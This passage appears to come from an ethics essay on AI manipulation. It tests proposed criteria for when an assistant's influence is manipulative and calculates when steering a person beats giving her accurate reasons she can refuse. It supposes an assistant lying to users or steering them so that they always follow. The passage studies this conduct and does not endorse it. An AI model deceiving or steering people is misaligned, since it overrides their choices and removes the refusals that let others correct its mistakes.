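On its own, the removal test is too strict about some kinds of dependence and too lenient about steering. Someone who relies on a powered wheelchair loses a great deal when it breaks down, yet nobody has manipulated her. A fairer baseline is the power she would have had if she had never used the wheelchair. The third machine steers the player but passes the test easily, because its influence ends with the game.

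The test about other goals comes closest to catching all the worrying cases here, but it would allow the assistant to lie to Ana and Ben as long as every goal stayed within reach, so the accuracy test is also necessary. Endorsement is most useful for cases that these two tests don't settle, such as a nudge that misleads nobody and that the person can resist with some effort.

### Whether only the direction matters

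Some people would reject the search for a line because they think all help influences the person, so the only question is whether it moves her towards something better. The first cost game supports the premise. That machine had no model of the person and was not trying to move her, yet changing how fast it adapted moved her from −0.2 to 0.2. A designer who has to pick some speed can't avoid influencing her, and one who knows the effect might as well pick the speed that is best for her.

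An assistant can be wrong about which option is better for a person, and how it influences her affects whether anyone can correct the mistake. Suppose it picks the better option 90% of the time. If it steers her so that she always follows, she gets the better option 90% of the time. If it gives her accurate reasons and lets her refuse, and she accepts its correct choices and catches 80% of its mistakes, she gets the better option 98% of the time.

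She might also refuse good advice. If she does so at a rate $w$, her chance of getting the better option is

$$0.9(1 - w) + 0.1 \times 0.8,$$

which is above 90% only if $w$ is below about 9%. On results alone, then, steering can win when the assistant is reliable and the person is not. Defenders of her right to refuse can answer that she may care about making the choice herself, which this calculation leaves out. They can also point out that the 90% is usually the assistant's own estimate, and that people who always follow it produce no refusals from which anyone could learn that the estimate is too high.
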